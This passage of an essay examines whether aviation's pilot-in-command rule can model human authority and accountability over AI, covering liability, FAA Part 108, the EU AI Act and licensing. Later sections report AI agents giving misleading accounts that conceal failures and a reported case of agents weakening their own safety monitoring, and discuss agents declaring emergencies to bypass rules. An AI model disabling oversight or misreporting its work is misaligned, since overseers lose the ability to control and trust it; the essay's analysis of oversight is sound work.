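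They think the operator should remain accountable because it buys, configures and maintains the automation and writes the procedures for using it. They compare this to maintenance, where an airline that hires an outside repair shop must still make sure the work was done properly. For this to work with automation, the operator needs to understand how the system makes decisions and be able to configure it to follow company procedures. The manufacturer would have to define the limits of what the system can do.

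These conditions matter because an airline that buys a system it can neither inspect nor adjust controls little beyond whether to use it, much like the captain with the faulty assistant. Some of the paper's contributors work for Wing and Wisk, which are developing highly automated aircraft, so they have an interest in how responsibility is divided between maker and operator. The paper leaves legal liability out of its scope.

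Elish and Hwang would put more of the liability on manufacturers. They argue that a system can work as its designers intended and still surprise its user. They would treat such a surprise like a defect and hold the manufacturer strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. A manufacturer could avoid this liability by disclosing how the system makes decisions and giving users adequate guidance and controls for when it fails. They reason that manufacturers have the most data on how their systems perform and can change the design most cheaply.

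This argument was developed mainly for driverless cars, whose owners have no special training. It applies less well to airlines, which employ trained pilots and can demand information from suppliers. It does fit the misheard clearance, where the airline could remove the assistant but perhaps only the maker could improve it.

Moving accountability to the operating company would also leave a gap in emergencies. Blanks and colleagues note that American rules allow only the pilot in command, not the company, to deviate from them in an emergency. If the pilot were removed and the law stayed the same, the company would answer for the flight without the pilot's power to break the rules. They suggest that regulators might approve certain emergency actions in advance, but leave open whether a decision made before the flight would count as an exercise of command.

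### The FAA's proposal for drones

The FAA has proposed putting much of this shift into law for small, low-flying drones. In August 2025 it published *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, a proposed rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. The rule would become Part 108 of the federal aviation regulations. NAAA, the trade association for agricultural aviation, says it would cover flights at or below 400 feet for purposes such as package delivery, farming and aerial surveys.

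Under the proposed Part 108, an operator's staff would not need FAA pilot certificates, but the operator would have to ensure that they are qualified. Each operator would have an operations supervisor, responsible for the overall safety of the operation, and a flight coordinator, who oversees individual aircraft. The flight coordinator would replace or supplement the remote pilot in command whom Part 107 requires. *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here*, an article in Commercial UAV News, describes this as a move from certifying individuals to holding the organisation accountable.

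The Part 108 proposal goes further than the Law Commission, which would shift the pilot's duties only once nobody can intervene. Under Part 108, someone who oversees a delivery drone and would count as its remote pilot in Britain could instead be a flight coordinator. The coordinator would not need a pilot's certificate, and the company they work for would carry the main responsibility.

Part 108 is not yet law. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final version since 10 July. The FAA had until 7 December to issue it.

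The proposal would also require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically to give way to a Part 108 drone in some circumstances. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, for the busier controlled airspace, and for flights over the most densely populated areas. In *Brouse*, the duty to avoid other aircraft fell on those in charge of the automatic aircraft, but here part of it would fall on the pilot of the crewed one. That would move responsibility away from the party that controls the automation, the opposite of what the critics want. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

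### Whether a company can answer for a flight

A common worry is that moving duties to a company makes it harder to establish who is at fault. A pilot is one identifiable person with a licence to lose. At an airline, one department might have bought the faulty assistant and another decided how crews should use it, and each could blame the other. Regulators may also hesitate to shut a company down. The Law Commission observes that revoking an air traffic service provider's certificate is a last resort, because the CAA generally has to keep services running. The Commission wants smaller penalties to be available against companies that manage drone traffic. Regulators would presumably be similarly reluctant to shut down a large airline.

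Criminal law is of limited help. The Commission says that prosecutions for breaking British aviation safety requirements are rare. It recommends reforming the main offence, which it says is unnecessarily complicated and unclear, particularly about defences.

Strict liability answers part of the objection, because the victim does not have to find out who inside the company was at fault. The Montreal Convention of 1999 makes airlines pay when passengers are killed or injured in an accident, and when baggage or cargo is damaged, even if the airline did nothing wrong. British law makes an aircraft's owner, or a company that leases it long term, strictly liable for damage to people and property on the ground. The Commission expects these rules to work for aircraft with no pilot on board, though some of those it consulted thought the guaranteed minimum for passengers might become too low.

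Strict liability also gives an operator a financial reason to remove a faulty system. This incentive is weaker for the manufacturer, whom victims can usually pursue only through negligence or product liability law. The Commission thinks both need review because of AI and automation, and began a separate project on product liability in 2025. Compensating victims also does not establish why an aircraft did what it did, or make any particular person answer for it.

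Part 108's operations supervisor would partly fill that last gap by giving each company an identifiable person in charge of safety. Whether that is fair would depend on the supervisor's power over the automation, such as the authority to ground the drones or insist on a software fix. A supervisor with neither power would be responsible without having real control, which is the position critics describe for pilots.

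## Using the rule as a model for human control of AI

Writers on AI often draw on aviation, but few use the pilot in command as a model. Those who do want one or more of three things: a human who has final authority, a named person who is accountable for the outcome, and someone who may suspend the normal rules in an emergency. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, a hospital can let its doctors overrule a diagnostic system and still leave it unclear who is accountable for a missed tumour.

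### Who has borrowed it, and for what

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite aviation mainly for accountability. They want clearer liability for the developers of the most advanced AI systems, and aviation software is one of their four case studies. They say aviation treats automation as a tool under human accountability, which makes it clear who is liable at each stage from development to use. They do not base their argument on the pilot in command specifically. The accountable human could equally be a pilot or someone who works for the software's maker, so critics of the pilot-in-command rule could cite the same passage.

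*Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026) is a more explicit example, from medicine. Ong, Merle and colleagues, mostly eye specialists writing with flight-safety staff from Lufthansa, want doctors to treat AI as a "digital copilot", with the clinician as "pilot-in-command" and accountable for the overall judgement. However, they add that developers, safety engineers and organisations must share that accountability. Section 91.3 makes no such allowance, so their proposal gives clinicians the pilot's full final authority but only part of the pilot's accountability.

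Sellen and Horvitz make a similar comparison in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, a 2024 opinion article in Communications of the ACM. They describe the human as the pilot, who has final responsibility, and give the AI a supporting role. They concede that a machine may be more accurate at some predictive or diagnostic tasks, but they would still keep the human in charge, partly because this makes explicit who is accountable. The Law Commission similarly wants one responsible person for the sake of clarity.

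Calling an AI a "co-pilot" may understate the liability of the person who relies on it. A captain can occasionally escape liability by having relied on a first officer, but probably not by having relied on software.

In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, the physician Lazarus (2026) rejects the comparison between medical AI and automatic landing because a patient, unlike a runway, is not fixed. Lazarus prefers to compare doctors to a pilot "who remains responsible even when the machine is flying", but also thinks that responsibility for an automatic landing is unambiguous. This overstates how clear responsibility is in aviation. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts that investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system, and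 regulators found that Boeing had misled the FAA about it.

Other writers draw on aviation but not on the pilot's command authority. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) recommends that surgeons keep up their unaided skills as pilots do, and Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop* compares office workers who check AI output to pilots who manage automated systems. By contrast, Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* uses the history of the autopilot to argue against relying on a human in the loop for military AI, and claims that mandatory human control has never been standard practice when people delegate to machines. That is true of hands-on control, which pilots gave up gradually, but the law has always required a human in command of an airliner.

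Nobody among these writers proposes to carry the emergency deviation power over to AI in general. The closest proposal concerns fighter aircraft.

Crootof and colleagues explain why it matters which part of the rule people borrow. They identify nine roles that a human in the loop might play, and criticize policymakers for rarely saying which one they want. A pilot in command plays at least three: correcting errors, taking over when the automation breaks down, and being accountable. Some of the other roles, such as preserving jobs or showing the public that action has been taken, have little to do with safety.

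Adding a human may also help only up to a point. Michigan once used software, with no human involvement, to accuse people of unemployment-benefit fraud, and an audit found that 93% of its determinations were wrong. When a human reviewed the accusations, 44% were still wrong.

### Time and information to intervene

Aviation rules limit what pilots have to judge in the moment. Pilots may use automatic landing systems only within certified limits for crosswind and other conditions. Ong and colleagues also describe a rule that pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing must reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they do. These rules fail if the crew lacks information to begin with. Training materials for the 737 MAX did not adequately describe the flight-control system that contributed to the crashes, so its pilots had final authority over an aircraft that Boeing had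 not fully explained to them.

People who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf, are usually worse off than pilots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that produce plans, actions and text faster than anyone can meaningfully review. Agents also ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says. The information an agent gives its supervisor may also be false, because its stated reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions, and its reports can conceal failures.

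Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. Control means acting before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight mostly means detecting failures, correcting them or creating incentives to avoid them, either afterwards or through policy. On these definitions, a pilot who disconnects the autopilot exercises control, and the FAA exercises oversight when it later asks why. A company that reviews its agents' logs every Friday has oversight of them, but the review doesn't give anyone a pilot's final authority over what the agents do.

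Real-time supervision requires a person who understands the system and can act before the harm occurs. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can supervise AI-written changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will affect.

A human can therefore have a pilot's final authority only over AI decisions that arrive slowly enough and are clear enough to judge. For example, an accountant could approve or reject an agent's request to pay a new supplier. When an agent makes thousands of small edits an hour, nobody could judge each one, so someone would have to set limits in advance, as aviation does for automatic landing, and make sure the agent cannot exceed them.

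### A licensed and trained overseer

Airline pilots must hold a licence and keep their skills current. Ong and colleagues report that the European Union requires 48 hours in a simulator every three years. The FAA has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must maintain their manual flying skills and check that automated outputs are reasonable.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a similar requirement for AI. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let a designated person oversee, question and override their output, as explained in the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026). Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", according to *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?*. Malaysia has proposed a right to review by a person with the competence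 and authority to overrule the system. These measures set standards of competence but don't create a licence that an authority can suspend.

Most people who use AI agents meet no such standard. The person who wants the task done usually also oversees the agent, and may know little about the agent or the task. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also rely too heavily on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

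Doctors are a better match for pilots, because they already hold licences and can lose them. But a medical licence does not cover a particular AI system in the way a type rating covers a particular aircraft. Doctors' unaided skills can also decline. Ong and colleagues cite a study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Their detection rate was six percentage points lower after researchers took the AI away. Ong and colleagues propose a minimum amount of unaided practice and unannounced breaks from AI to test whether clinicians can still manage without it.

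The pilot's licence is therefore a practical model for professions that already license their members, and perhaps for operators of critical infrastructure, but much less so for the general public. Licensing also depends on the machine staying roughly the same. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that developers now release AI systems in shorter cycles and that a system's performance can drift after release. A type rating for an AI model might be out of date within months.

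### One commander or a chain of companies

After an airline accident, it is usually easy to establish who was in command, even if it is hard to tell who was at fault.

Often no one person is responsible for an AI system the way a pilot in command is responsible for a flight. The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which must document and test a high-risk system, and the deployer, which must monitor it and appoint overseers. A company that substantially modifies or rebrands the system becomes a provider itself. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, so people harmed by AI must rely on 27 national legal systems and a revised directive on defective products. For general-purpose models, Kierans and colleagues think liability might also extend to the companies that supplied data or computing power.

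Agents complicate this further because they can delegate work to each other. Mitchell and colleagues describe failures in which one agent does not pass on information that another needs, or does not ask for it. A user who approved only the original task might never see the exchange between the agents.

A law could still require every deployment to have a named commander, as the Law Commission would when one remote pilot oversees several aircraft. Victims and regulators would then know whom to ask first, but they might look no further. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain chose to use it in manual mode, without knowing that this removed safeguards against accidental transfers of steering. Crootof and colleagues report that the US Navy charged him with homicide, then committed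 nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the system to its destroyers. The pilot in command's role descends from that of a ship's master, so the case is a warning to anyone who would extend that role to AI.

Companies can also make the user a commander by contract. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) argues that AI developers can write duties for the user into manuals and terms of sale, then use any lapse as a defence. Tesla's manual tells drivers to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel while the software steers, and Tschider says such requirements largely explain why the company had won most of the lawsuits up to then. These users know the least about how the AI works and have little power to negotiate. Tschider would shift liability to the people "outside the loop" who select the data and design, train and test the system.

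Making the developer responsible would go a step beyond moving a pilot's duties to the operator. It suits cases where only the developer could have found the fault. It suits cases less well where a company makes a risky choice of its own, such as giving an agent access to its payroll, because the developer may not have been able to foresee or prevent that choice.

Crootof and colleagues suggest a fairer test for the individual. A human might legitimately be responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. This is close to what people who debate autonomous weapons call meaningful human control. A doctor who considers a recommendation before choosing a treatment could pass the test, but an employee who approves hundreds of an AI agent's actions an hour would not.

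A named commander is therefore a reasonable addition to the duties of deployers and developers, but not a substitute for them. Gaube and colleagues propose that some people watch individual outputs, others look for patterns over weeks, and others enforce legal requirements. Airlines already divide responsibility in a similar way between the captain and the dispatchers and managers on the ground.

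### A machine that does not contest its controls

A pilot who disconnects an autopilot expects it to stay disconnected, and an autopilot does not interfere with the systems that monitor it. Aircraft automation can work against the crew, as it did on the 737 MAX, but the cause there was a design flaw that engineers could find and correct.

AI developers cannot assume that a human overseer will keep final authority. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Even if such behaviour is rare, it undermines human authority more directly than a slow or inattentive overseer does, because the overseer might never learn that there was anything to override.

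The commander of a hijacked aircraft keeps legal command under the Tokyo Convention, but that does not help the commander retake the cockpit. Similarly, a rule that gives a human final authority over an AI agent needs technical support, such as a way to stop the agent without its cooperation and records the agent cannot alter. Manheim and Homewood consider the ability to detect failures essential to any oversight. They also say it is far from clear that anyone will ever be able to control the most advanced AI systems robustly.

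### Who would hold the emergency power

The pilot's right to break the rules could correspond to a human's right to depart from the rules that normally govern an AI system, or to the system's right to depart from them itself. Suppose a hospital uses AI to schedule its operating theatres, and any change to the list needs two signatures. After a train crash, the duty surgeon might clear the list alone and explain the decision the next day. This closely resembles what a pilot does under section 91.3(b). It would be different if the software decided there was an emergency and cancelled the operations itself.

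*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) would allow a machine a limited version of this power. The pilot keeps explicit authority, but the aircraft may act on exceptions authorised in advance when there is no time for a human to respond. An automatic pull-up after the pilot loses consciousness might be an example. The exceptions would have to be certified, limited in scope, clearly announced by the aircraft and open to audit afterwards. This is closer to an extra rule than to a pilot's discretion, because people decide beforehand what counts as an emergency.

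There are good reasons not to give general-purpose AI agents more than that. Unlike a pilot, an agent has no certificate to lose, and Mitchell and colleagues' evidence on misleading accounts suggests that investigators could not rely on its report of what it did. An agent that could declare its own emergencies could bypass any rule that interfered with its task, and many copies of the same model might make the same misjudgment at once.

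The human's emergency power is easier to defend, and its most useful form for AI may be the power to stop the system without waiting for anyone's approval. Unlike an aircraft in flight, many AI systems can stop safely, but not in every case. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a driverless car that pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong, which works only if somebody notices.

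### Whether AI governance could build what aviation built

The best defense of the analogy is that aviation had to make a pilot's command workable by building training, certification and accident reporting around it, and AI governance could do the same for human control of AI. Ong and colleagues write that reforms to prepare pilots for automation began in the late 1970s and became standard practice by the late 1990s. These reforms took decades of accident investigations and advocacy. Medicine has already adopted checklists, simulator training and aviation's "just culture" of incident reporting, which encourages people to report mistakes by not punishing honest ones.

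Aviation's documentation practices could also transfer to AI. Aviation software standards such as DO-178C require developers to keep records throughout a program's life so that regulators can audit it. Kierans and colleagues argue that this helped innovation by making liability more predictable. Manheim and Homewood propose a short form for AI on which a company would state each supervision method's purpose, what the human does, what conditions the method depends on, how it could fail and when someone will review it. Filling in the form honestly would make it hard for a company to claim control over a thousand agents if their only supervisor is one tired employee.

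This reply is convincing about training, reporting and records, which depend mainly on money and political will, but less convincing about certification. Regulators can certify an aircraft because they can test it and expect it to keep behaving as it did in the tests. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that AI may gain unforeseen capabilities, pose risks while still in development and be used in unpredictable ways, and that aviation is struggling to adapt its own validation methods to AI. Ong and colleagues leave open whether engineers can make generative AI operate within clearly defined limits.

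Aviation's reforms also took about twenty years and did not end the problem. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 set the automatic throttle incorrectly on the approach to San Francisco and relied on it to maintain speed. They realised too late that the aircraft had become too slow to fly, and it crashed.
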